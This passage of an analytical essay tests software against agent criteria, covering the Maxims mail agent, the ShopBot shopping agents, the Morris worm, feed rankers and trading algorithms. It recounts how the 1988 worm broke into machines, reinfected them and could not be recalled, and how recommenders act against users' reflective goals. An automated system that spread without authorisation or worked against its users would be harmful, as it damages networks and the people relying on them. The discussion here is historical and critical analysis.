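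Maxims passes all five of Franklin and Graesser's tests. It read the mailbox, moved messages, monitored the mailbox for weeks or months, and had a built-in goal of handling mail as its user would. Its actions also changed what it would read next. Unlike Herbert, Maxims satisfies the weak notion of agency as well. It responded to new mail, offered to take over unassigned chores, acted alone when its confidence was high enough, and communicated with its user and other agents. A cautious user could remove most of its autonomy by setting every do-it threshold so high that Maxims would only make suggestions.

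### BargainFinder and ShopBot

Andersen Consulting developed BargainFinder in 1995 to compare the prices of music CDs at online shops. *Adaptive Assistants for Customized E-Shopping* (Menczer, Street and Monge, 2002) calls it the first shopping agent. BargainFinder's programmers had to write separate code for each shop because every shop laid out its pages differently.

ShopBot, from the University of Washington, needed only the address of a shop's home page. Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997), in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, describe how it learned to use a shop that it had never visited:

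1. It followed links from the home page and collected the forms it came across, discarding obvious misfits such as those that wanted a name and address. It fetched only a limited number of pages so as not to overload the site.
2. It decided what to type in each box by comparing the words beside the box with a list of synonyms for product details.
3. It searched for products with nonsense names, to learn what the shop's "not found" page looked like.
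4. It searched for several popular products and counted any page that didn't resemble the "not found" page as a success. If most of these searches failed, it gave up on the form.
5. It cut away the material that all the successful pages shared at the top and bottom, split the rest into lines, and reduced each line to a pattern of formatting codes and text.
6. It gave each pattern a point for every line that contained text, another for every line with a price, and another for every line with the product details it needed. It took the highest-scoring pattern to be the shop's way of listing a product.

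ShopBot chose the form that led to the best score. The process took 5 to 15 minutes per shop, and ShopBot only had to repeat it if the shop redesigned its site. When a user asked for a product, ShopBot searched all the shops at once, picked out the lines that fitted each shop's pattern and listed the results with the cheapest first. It did this without understanding English. Doorenbos and colleagues relied on shops making their pages regular so that human customers could find things.

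In a test of ShopBot, seven people new to online shopping tried to find the best prices for four software products. The table gives the average for each group.

| Group | Time | Navigator | eXceed | Word | Quicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopBot (3 people) | 13 min 20 s | $30.71 | $373.06 | $282.71 | $42.95 |
| Web search and a list of 12 shops (2 people) | 112 min 30 s | $38.21 | Not found | $282.71 | $41.50 |
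| Web search only (2 people) | 58 min 30 s | $40.95 | $610.00 | $294.97 | $42.95 |

The differences in time are large, but seven people are too few to settle much. Oddly, the people with a list of shops took longest. Doorenbos and colleagues suspected that checking shops one by one was so tedious that it also led to mistakes. One person in that group beat ShopBot on Quicken by using a shop ShopBot didn't know about.

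To test how widely their method worked, ShopBot's designers asked someone unfamiliar with it to find software shops that had a search page. ShopBot could use all ten shops this person found, although the designers had already studied four of them and had to help it find the search page at one. After a day's work on describing CDs, ShopBot could also use four CD stores, while the hand-coded BargainFinder could use three.

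### Whether waiting for a request rules out initiative

ShopBot is harder to score than Maxims because it did nothing until somebody wanted a price. Two of its designers, Etzioni and Weld, had already listed desirable agent qualities in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (1995). They treat taking the initiative as part of autonomy, which they divide into several qualities. One is being "self-starting", which means sensing changes in the environment and deciding when to act, unlike a standard program that the user invokes directly. Another is being goal-oriented, which means accepting a high-level request and working out how and where to satisfy it. ShopBot's pro-activeness is disputed because it lacks the first quality but shows the second rather well.

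ShopBot's temporal continuity is disputed too. A price search ran once and stopped, but the learning process explored a shop for several minutes, and ShopBot kept the results for later use. We could also dispute whether it acted on its environment, since a search doesn't change the shop's stock or prices. Its social ability depends on whether filling in a search form counts as using a communication language. The same assessment applies to BargainFinder.

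IntelliShopper, a later shopping agent built by Menczer and colleagues, had a much better claim to initiative than ShopBot. It stored its users' requests and kept checking auction sites for new items after they had logged out. This made it more of an agent than ShopBot but not noticeably more dangerous, because it still only reported what it found. Its designers assumed that users would make their purchases elsewhere.

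### Why mistakes cost little

In the Elon University collection, Maes says that agents "will always make mistakes" and that anyone who delegates a task gives up some accuracy. With Maxims, the usual mistake would be a message in the wrong folder, which the user could fix in a few seconds. Deleting an important message or forwarding a private one to the wrong person would be more serious, but the user set the level of confidence required for such actions. A mistake also affected one person's mail, whereas the filters that now rank social media feeds do so for millions of people.

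There is little evidence of how Maxims performed in real use. When Maes and Kozierok published their results, they had tried the mail agent only on simulated users. They had tested the same method more thoroughly on seven simulated calendar agents, which learned to make mostly correct predictions and had low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. These results are encouraging for the thresholds, but Maes and Kozierok acknowledged that real users are less consistent. The case for calling Maxims harmless therefore depends more on how little it could do than on a long safety record. If we accept that case, Maxims is a counterexample to the claim that every agent is dangerous, even for readers who insist on the weak notion.

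ShopBot made a more predictable mistake. It could not distinguish upgrades from the full product, so it put upgrades at the top of the list because they were cheaper. A shopper could notice this before paying, since ShopBot could not buy anything. Doorenbos and colleagues listed six things that a sophisticated shopping assistant should eventually do, such as finding reviews and watching for discounts, but paying was not among them.

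Shops liked these agents less than shoppers did. When Doorenbos and colleagues watched BargainFinder try eight stores, three blocked it. At two others it failed to find products that were on sale, perhaps because its hand-written code was faulty or out of date. According to Menczer and colleagues, some retailers blocked BargainFinder because they did not want to compete on price, and it eventually shut down. Excite, a web company, bought ShopBot's technology and sold it under the name Jango, but soon replaced it with an agent that favoured vendors. By 2002 most shopping agents available to the public listed only shops that paid to take part. Menczer and colleagues thought this left shoppers with higher prices and less choice. If so, the harm came from who paid for the agents, since the agents had not become more autonomous.

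Weld and Etzioni worried about more capable assistants, such as their own Internet Softbot, which used ordinary UNIX commands to sense and act. It could look through directories, find people's addresses, send mail, transfer files and compress archives, so it could do much more damage than an assistant that compares prices. In 1994, in the article that proposed the *dont-disturb* rule, they warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had a credible way to make them safe. A year later they wrote that a powerful software agent was "more dangerous than desirable" without a guarantee that it would respect its owner's interests.

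They also noticed that mistakes are easier to undo in software because most actions there can be reversed. An agent that has uncompressed old mail to search it, for example, can compress it again. Deleting the only copy of a file cannot be reversed, which is why their standard example of harm involved deletion. Their safety rules had a weakness, because the planner that checked them assumed that the agent had complete and correct information and that nothing else was changing the world. Neither is true on the Internet, where the Softbot did much of its work.

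### A program that spread by itself

Franklin and Graesser included computer viruses in their taxonomy without explaining how a virus meets their definition. The best-known early example was strictly speaking a worm, and it suits their purpose better than most. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, defines a worm as a program that runs independently and can send a working copy of itself to other machines. A virus attaches itself to another program and does nothing until somebody runs that program. A worm therefore meets the definition's requirement that an agent keep running, which a virus in this narrow sense might not.

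Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in computer network security. The worm entered computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using arrangements that let trusted machines connect without a password. Morris meant it to spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention.

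Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down. The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally left it alone if it did. But a programmer could have kept the worm out by making a clean computer falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm install another copy every seventh time a computer reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer.

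If each copy checked seven infected computers an hour (an invented figure), it would add an average of one new copy an hour, so the number of copies would double every hour. An average of one copy per infected computer at nine in the evening would become 512 by six the next morning, if the computers kept running. With a ratio of one in 700 instead of one in seven, the number would grow by only 1 per cent an hour, and the average would be about five after a week. Morris had also designed the worm to disappear when a computer shut down, which usually happened every week or two, so at the lower ratio it might have gone largely unnoticed.

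Every extra copy of the worm led to more checks and so to more copies, which is the opposite of how a thermostat's feedback works. Spafford describes computers filling up with running copies until some could do no other work and some failed completely.

Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm infected. GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, traced the widely reported figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the machines at MIT. Somebody had applied that percentage to the whole Internet of about 60,000 computers, although other sites did not necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated between 1,000 and 3,000, while Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000.

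Estimates of the cost are rougher still. The Harvard researcher estimated between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center reported losses of $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory $100,000, mostly for staff time. If those figures are right, the bottom of the researcher's range must be too low. The laboratories' figures also don't fit the court's estimate of between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

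GAO found that the worm caused no permanent damage. It did not destroy or alter files, and most sites had removed it within two days. But computer experts told GAO that with slight changes the program could have erased files, or gone undetected for weeks while it altered information.

### The same criteria applied to both

The worm passes Franklin and Graesser's tests about as clearly as Maxims does. It collected information about the computer it was on and the network around it, copied itself to other machines, and kept running to pursue a goal Morris had built in. Its actions also changed what it would sense later, because after it infected a computer, its next check there would detect the infection.

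The worm was autonomous and reactive, and it was proactive in that it searched for computers nobody had pointed it to. Only its social ability is doubtful. Copies of the worm exchanged files and simple signals, which could loosely be called communication between agents.

| Item | Maxims | BargainFinder and ShopBot | Morris worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses its environment | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Acts on it | Pass | Disputed | Pass |
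| Over time | Pass | Disputed | Pass |
| Own agenda | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Affects later sensing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Autonomy | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Social ability | Pass | Disputed | Disputed |
| Reactivity | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pro-activeness | Pass | Disputed | Pass |

The worm is a dangerous agent, which supports the idea that agency and danger go together. Maxims is evidence against it, because it is harmless but scores at least as high as the worm on every item. The shopping agents score lowest and also did little harm. The table covers only a few systems, chosen because they are well known, so it can't be used to estimate how strong the connection is.

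The systems also differ in whether they had permission, which the criteria leave out. Maxims acted for its user with that user's consent. The worm had Morris's permission but not that of the people whose computers it entered. The court paid close attention to this. Morris had legitimate access to some computers on the network and was entitled to send mail and look up other users, but the worm did neither and instead broke in through flaws in the programs for those tasks. The Softbot used those programs as intended, to send mail and look people up.

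A system can be dangerous even when it is installed with permission, as MCAS was when Boeing put it in its own aircraft. Morris did not mean to bring computers down, but the court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. Programs that copy themselves between machines are not always hostile either. Spafford notes that researchers at Xerox built worms in the late 1970s to do useful work on cooperating computers, and that some people objected to calling Morris's program a worm because they thought of worms as non-destructive.

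Maxims was also easier to stop than the worm. A Maxims user who disliked what the agent was doing could raise a threshold. Franklin and Graesser remark that a user may be unable to call back an agent that moves around the Internet, and this had already happened to Morris. When he saw how fast the worm was spreading, he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

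## Recommender systems

The mail agent Maxims learned from one person's past actions and then sorted that person's mail. Social media companies now apply much the same idea to hundreds of millions of people, but they set the software's objective themselves. Their recommender systems choose and order the items on a user's screen, usually by predicting how the user will respond. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that two companies whose products rely on recommenders had negligently harmed a young woman. It is less clear how much of the harm the recommenders caused, and whether a recommender is an agent.

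### How a feed ranker works

The earliest social media feeds needed no predictions, because they simply showed the latest posts from the accounts a user followed. A ranked feed goes through a longer cycle, which starts when somebody opens the app:

1. The service gathers candidates. It may hold hundreds of millions of posts, so quick searches first narrow these down to perhaps a thousand, including recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that similar users liked.
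2. A neural network predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. It estimates the probability of every response the company cares about, such as a like, a reply, a share or a request to hide the post.
3. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. It sorts the posts by score and sends the top ones to the screen, often after small adjustments such as spacing out posts from the same account.
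5. The service logs what the user does with each post, including scrolling past it.
6. The company retrains the network on the new logs, so that its predictions fit what users have been doing lately.

For a user u and a post p, the score is

score(u, p) = w₁P₁(u, p) + w₂P₂(u, p) + … + wₖPₖ(u, p)

where P₁ to Pₖ are the predicted probabilities of the k responses and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. The network learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. A response that suggests annoyance, such as hiding a post, normally gets a negative weight.

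Suppose there are only two candidates. One is a friend's photo of a new garden, and the other is a stranger's post mocking the town where the reader lives. With invented weights and probabilities, the sums might look like this:

| Response | Weight | Probability for the photo | Probability for the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Share | 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
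| Hide | −20 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | **0.33** | **0.58** |

The insult goes to the top of the feed because it scores higher on replies, although the reader is far more likely to enjoy the photo and ten times as likely to hide the insult. The formula has no term for anger, so a furious reply earns the same 10 points as a friendly one. This ranking doesn't require anyone at the company to have wanted the reader to be angry, but it does depend on how many points someone chose to give a reply. At 5 points the two posts would tie, and at anything less the photo would rank first.

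Retraining can strengthen the effect. If readers like this one keep answering insults, the network might raise its estimated probability of a reply to the next insult from 0.06 to 0.08, which would raise the score from 0.58 to 0.78. People who write insults also notice how many replies they get.

Some recommenders look further ahead than the next response. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, considers a video recommender that engineers train by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions earn the most of some numerical reward. The reward here is watch time, and the recommender learns to maximise the expected value of

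r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the watch time from the first recommendation, r₁ from the second and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later minutes count for less. Take γ as 0.9. A ten-minute video after which the viewer leaves is worth 10. A six-minute video that leads the viewer to watch two more of the same length is worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26, so the recommender would choose that one.

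### One request or the whole service

Whether a feed ranker is an agent depends on how much of this cycle we count as the system. The narrowest choice is a single request, in which the ranker returns an ordered list of posts to the app and stops. It takes in facts about the reader and the posts, and has a built-in goal of getting the highest score. But it shows no initiative, and it also fails two of Franklin and Graesser's tests because it doesn't keep running and can't sense anything afterwards. A spell checker that runs on request fails them for the same reasons.

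The whole service fits the criteria much better. It runs for years, changes what people see, and strongly affects what it senses later. A post that the ranker ranks low gets few replies, and that result goes into the logs that train the next version. Even if engineers stopped the retraining, part of this loop would remain, because the ranker uses each reader's recent behaviour as input.

| Item | One ranking request | Whole service |
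|---|---|---|
| Senses its environment | Pass | Pass |
| Acts on it | Disputed | Pass |
| Over time | Fail | Pass |
| Own agenda | Pass | Pass |
| Affects later sensing | Fail | Pass |
| Autonomy | Disputed | Pass |
| Social ability | Fail | Disputed |
| Reactivity | Pass | Pass |
| Pro-activeness | Fail | Disputed |

Whether the recommender service meets some of the agent criteria is disputed, mostly because of its notifications. The ranker runs only when somebody opens the app, but the service also sends messages that bring people back to it. Sending these messages looks like initiative and, on a generous reading, like communication.

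One could object that the service is a collection of models and databases, along with the engineers who set the weights and approve each new version, rather than one system. On that view the company is the agent and the ranker is its instrument, like the hammer in Franklin's example of the carpenter. The objection has some force, but no engineer looks at the individual choices. Maxims also met the autonomy criterion, although its user set the thresholds.

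### Crook's agential profiles

Crook, of the University of Bayreuth, avoids the yes-or-no question by scoring systems on eight dimensions drawn from philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI. A system's scores together make up its *agential profile*. Crook's rough estimates for the video recommender are as follows:

| Dimension | Meaning | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Starts actions without outside prompting | Low to moderate |
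| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about particular results in varied conditions | High |
| Reflexivity | Reflects on its own goals and reasons | Very low |
| Structural coherence | Has parts that work together | High |
| Embodiment | Has a physical body in an environment | Very low |
| Flexibility | Adapts its behaviour to the context | Moderate to high |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour with experience | Fairly high |
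| Temporal coherence | Coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |

Autonomy here is closer to what Wooldridge and Jennings call pro-activeness. The recommender scores poorly on it because it acts only when a user prompts it, although nobody supervises its choices.

Crook then distinguishes what makes people *recognise* an agent from what makes an agent hard to *negotiate*, though the two usually go together. Research on infants and on perception suggests that people recognise agents automatically, from cues such as a body, self-initiated movement, visible pursuit of a goal and persistence over time. To negotiate an agent, in Crook's sense, is to keep achieving our own goals while dealing with it. A runner who meets a growling dog can see at once that they may need to change route. Other people are harder to deal with than dogs partly because they learn quickly and adapt, and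 those abilities aren't immediately visible.

A recommender has few of the features that lead people to recognise a system as an agent, and many of the features that make negotiation with it hard. Crook accepts that these features overlap, because goal-directedness matters for both. But a person looking at a feed sees a list of posts and has little chance to notice that the system is steadily working towards a target.

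This would not matter if the recommender's target suited its users. Crook therefore adds the idea of an *adversarial* system. System A is adversarial towards person B if A behaves as if it were maximising some measure whose value depends on B acting against B's own higher-order goals. These are goals that people choose on reflection and pursue over time, such as health or a career. An action x goes against such a goal y if a reasonable alternative x′ would have given the person a better chance of reaching it:

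P(y given x) < P(y given x′).

For example, staying up until 2 a.m. watching videos makes a person less likely to pass an exam that morning than going to bed would. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it can apply even if the recommender has no information about the exam. Crook appeals to higher-order goals because without them we might have to say that people prefer whatever they freely do, which would mean that nobody could watch too much.

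People who recognise a possible opponent think about how it might get in their way, and they avoid it, resist it or compromise. People who see only a list of videos take no such precautions, so they more easily fall into habits that they would reject on reflection. Crook proposes four conditions for saying that an AI system's agential profile helps to explain a harm:

1. The person suffers harm from acting against higher-order goals while using the system.
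2. The system is adversarial towards the person in the sense above.
3. The harm would have been absent or milder if the system had lacked its agential properties, such as learning and goal-directedness.
4. The harm would have been absent or milder if the person had recognised the system as an agent.

The third condition excludes simpler machines that do damage by malfunctioning, so this argument does not cover the MCAS crashes.

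Crook thinks that digital addiction plausibly meets all four conditions, but the evidence gets weaker from the first condition to the last. The evidence for the first is that many users report spending more time on these platforms than they would like, and that heavy use is associated with poorer mental health. For the second, Crook points out that platforms earn money from advertising and behave as if they were maximising time spent. This does not fully meet the definition, because platforms also profit from hours that users are happy to have spent, so the recommender is adversarial only with respect to the time beyond what users would like to spend.

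For the third condition, Crook cites two studies that associate recommendations or personalisation with excessive or addictive use. The fourth condition, which Crook calls the most contentious, is based on experiments in which people responded differently to software depending on how researchers described it. Crook regards this evidence as only suggestive. Researchers could test the condition directly by telling half of a platform's users that they are dealing with a goal-seeking system and checking whether those users become more careful. If they did, Crook suggests, the law could require companies to give such a notice.

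The same habits also have a simpler explanation. People smoke and overeat against their own long-term goals, and nobody thinks they would stop if they recognised a cigarette as an agent. Crook presents profiles as an addition to explanations from brain science, social psychology and product design.

If Crook is right, lacking some of the marks of an agent would make a recommender more dangerous, at least when it has the other marks and its goals conflict with ours.

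### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts by strangers. This choice gave researchers an unusual chance to test how a ranker affects its users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment without the company's involvement and report it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

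The polling company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed before the study and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm off in the first group and on in the second.

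| Outcome | Change when switched on | Change when switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |

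All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of those in the last column are. The 4.7-point shift means people gave somewhat more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be quite small. Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in which party people supported, or in affective polarisation, the difference in how people feel about the two parties.

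To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen on the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts on the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common there, and liberal posts about 3 per cent more common. Posts from political activists were also more common, while posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common.

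We can't tell from this why the ranker favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter (now X) already prioritised right-wing content when it introduced its algorithm in 2016, so Musk's ownership may not be the reason.

The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is the most informative result. A shortage of participants can't explain it, because the group that had the algorithm switched off was three times as large. Gauthier and colleagues found a more likely explanation, which is that people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so switching back would not have restored the old mixture. By the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts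 than those of similar users who had never switched.

The groups also differed from the start, since people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older and more often college-educated, and they used X more for serious news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics changed the results little, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality.

The experiment also changes how we should read an earlier result from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with the company replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues summarise that study, people saw a different mixture of political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. This does not show that ranking has no political effect, because the study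 tested only switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either. Ranking could already have influenced whom people followed by 2020, which may explain Meta's result. Another possible explanation is that Facebook differs from X. Switching Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it would help to decide between the two.

The experiment is better evidence of a hazard than of harm. It shows that a ranker can influence what people think about public affairs and whom they keep listening to. But a shift of a few points in opinion on immigration or Ukraine is not an injury or a violation of rights, the kinds of harm that the OECD's definition includes, and many of those who changed their minds may be content with their new views.

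It also gives some support to Crook's third condition, since the algorithmic feed increased use. It doesn't test the fourth, because although the algorithm affected participants who knew which feed they were on, there was no comparison group that didn't know.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Evidence of actual injury comes mainly from lawsuits. In the first to reach a jury in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM or Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found in March 2026, after a five-week trial, that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snapchat's owner,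 Snap, had settled before the trial.

Meta and Google asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but she refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube followed on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). One of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it is not a social media platform.

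Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), which reviews the litigation as of 30 October, mentions no ruling on either appeal. It reports that a second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, was about to start without Meta, TikTok or YouTube, which had all settled. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. The March verdict therefore remained the only one from the Los Angeles test cases, with thousands of similar lawsuits pending.

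State governments have also sued. A New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million the day before the Los Angeles verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with nearly all the other states. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) notes that the company did not admit wrongdoing. The size of the settlement suggests that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, but companies settle for many reasons, and no court fully tested the evidence.

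### How far the case concerned ranking

The Los Angeles jury did not isolate the effect of ranking. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post on them. A ranker selects from those posts, so the law could block a claim based on its choices. Kaley's lawyers concentrated instead on design features such as infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Lawyers for Meta and YouTube still objected repeatedly that the evidence was drifting into content.

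In separate federal litigation over such claims, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in August that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

The features and the ranking are hard to separate in practice. Autoplay usually relies on a recommender to choose the next video. Infinite scroll would also work on a chronological feed, but people would probably scroll less if the posts interested them less.

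Infinite scroll barely qualifies as an agent. It detects when the user is near the bottom of the page and loads more posts. It does not learn or choose, and its only aim is to keep the page full. If the jury was right about features like this one, some of the harm came from parts of the product that are less agentic than the ranker by almost any definition.

The states' settlement with Meta also deals mostly with features other than ranking. The terms listed by the California Attorney General include:

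- a block on using the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- a default block on notifications at night and during school hours
- a ban on showing users under 18 how many likes a post has

One term does deal with ranking, by letting users under 18 choose a feed that is not personalised. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, this feed is chronological, teenagers can also turn autoplay off, and parents can make either setting the default. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, criticised the agreement in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) for leaving the "engine" alone, by which it meant the advertising business that makes attention valuable, not the ranking software.

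An optional feed may not change much, since most participants in the experiment on X had stayed on the algorithmic feed, which was the default there.

### The dispute over addiction

Many researchers doubt that "addiction" is the right word. Neither the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-5) nor the World Health Organization's classification of diseases (ICD-11) lists social media addiction, although the ICD-11 lists gaming disorder. Some people clearly use these apps more than they want to, but that may be an ordinary bad habit. Crook sometimes treats the problem as addiction and sometimes as habit, and one of the main sources for the argument, a review by Bayer and colleagues, is about how people form and break social media habits.

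A second criticism is that most of the evidence Crook cites on mental health is correlational. Heavy use may make teenagers unhappy, but unhappy teenagers may also spend more time on their phones, and something else, such as trouble at home, could cause both. Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single ...". Meta has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its claim about complexity is hard to dispute.

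The verdict doesn't settle the scientific question either, because a civil jury decides whether a claim about one person is more likely true than not. It can reasonably find that two companies' negligence harmed Kaley without establishing how often their products harm other people, or whether those products do more harm than good on average.

Randomised experiments could give stronger evidence, because they avoid the problem of unhappy people choosing to use social media more. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on participants' reported life satisfaction. That counts against a large effect of ranking on adults over seven weeks. But the participants were about 50 years old on average, whereas the two teenagers in the second Los Angeles case said they had started on YouTube as early as age three and on the other platforms at around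 nine. The experiment also compared one feed with another, so it couldn't measure the effect of using X rather than not using it.

Crook's argument doesn't strictly depend on addiction. Its first condition requires only that people suffer harm by acting against goals they hold on reflection, and a bad habit could also cause such harm. Dropping the medical term would make the condition easier to meet, but the condition would then also cover much milder harms, such as an evening somebody later wishes they had spent differently.

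## Automated trading systems

We can measure what a trading program costs people more easily than what a feed ranker does, because exchanges record every trade and losses are in dollars. Two episodes in US markets have unusually full records. On 6 May 2010, shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value and regained it within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, one firm's trading software lost the firm more than $460 million. The programs in both cases ran unattended, and some followed very simple rules. Most still meet more of the criteria for agency than one would expect, which makes them weaker examples of dangerous software that isn't an agent.

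### Selling a fixed share of the volume

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price. A very large sale uses up the best offers to buy, and the rest sells at lower prices. Brokers therefore use execution algorithms, programs that divide a large order into small pieces and decide when to send each one.

One common kind follows volume. Every minute it looks up how much the whole market traded in the minute before, and sells a fixed fraction of that amount. If p is the fraction and Vₜ₋₁ is the previous minute's volume, its sales in minute t are

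Sₜ = p × Vₜ₋₁

until the order is complete. The reasoning is that a busy market can absorb more. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) notes that a fraction of 20 per cent is quite usual.

Volume measures the number of trades, so it can be high even when there are few buyers. A contract that changes hands ten times in a minute adds ten to the volume, even if nobody wants to keep it.

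Suppose the fraction is 9 per cent, and trading that has nothing to do with the algorithm runs at a steady 10,000 contracts a minute. The algorithm's own sales count towards the volume too. If other programs pass each contract around, so that it changes hands k times within the minute (counting the first sale), then

Sₜ = 0.09 × (10,000 + k × Sₜ₋₁).

With these invented figures, the algorithm sells the following numbers of contracts:

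| Minute | Buyer keeps the contract (k = 1) | Changes hands 6 times | Changes hands 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |

Sales settle at 989 a minute in the first case and at about twice that in the second. In the third they keep growing, because each contract sold adds 12 trades, and 9 per cent of 12 is 1.08, so every sale causes slightly more than one further sale in the next minute. This happens whenever each contract changes hands more than 1/0.09 times, or just over 11. Sales then keep increasing through the feedback loop, as the Morris worm's copies did, although demand from people who want to hold the contracts hasn't changed.

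*Market Microstructure Knowledge* models middlemen who keep a fraction q of what they buy and pass the rest on between the futures market and the stock market. Each round of trading is therefore (1 − q)² times the size of the one before. If the middlemen keep a tenth, each round is 81 per cent as large as the last, and if enough rounds fit into a minute, they still add several times the original sale to the volume.

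### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on an already volatile day, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect the company against a fall in shares it already owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time", so a falling price would not slow it down.

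The report describes what followed roughly like this:

1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, took up much of the early selling along with other buyers. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and sold shares, which carried the pressure into the stock market.
2. The high-frequency traders soon held as much as they were willing to hold, and began selling too. They also traded contracts back and forth among themselves, which the report calls a game of hot potato. Volume rose, and the algorithm sold faster.
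3. By 2:45:28 the offers to buy in the E-mini order book came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.
4. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. When it resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

The E-mini lost nearly 5 per cent in the three and a half minutes before the pause, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). The Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points and then regained nearly all of them within a quarter of an hour. Some individual shares moved much further. Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary customers'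 orders, though exchanges later cancelled many of the trades. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

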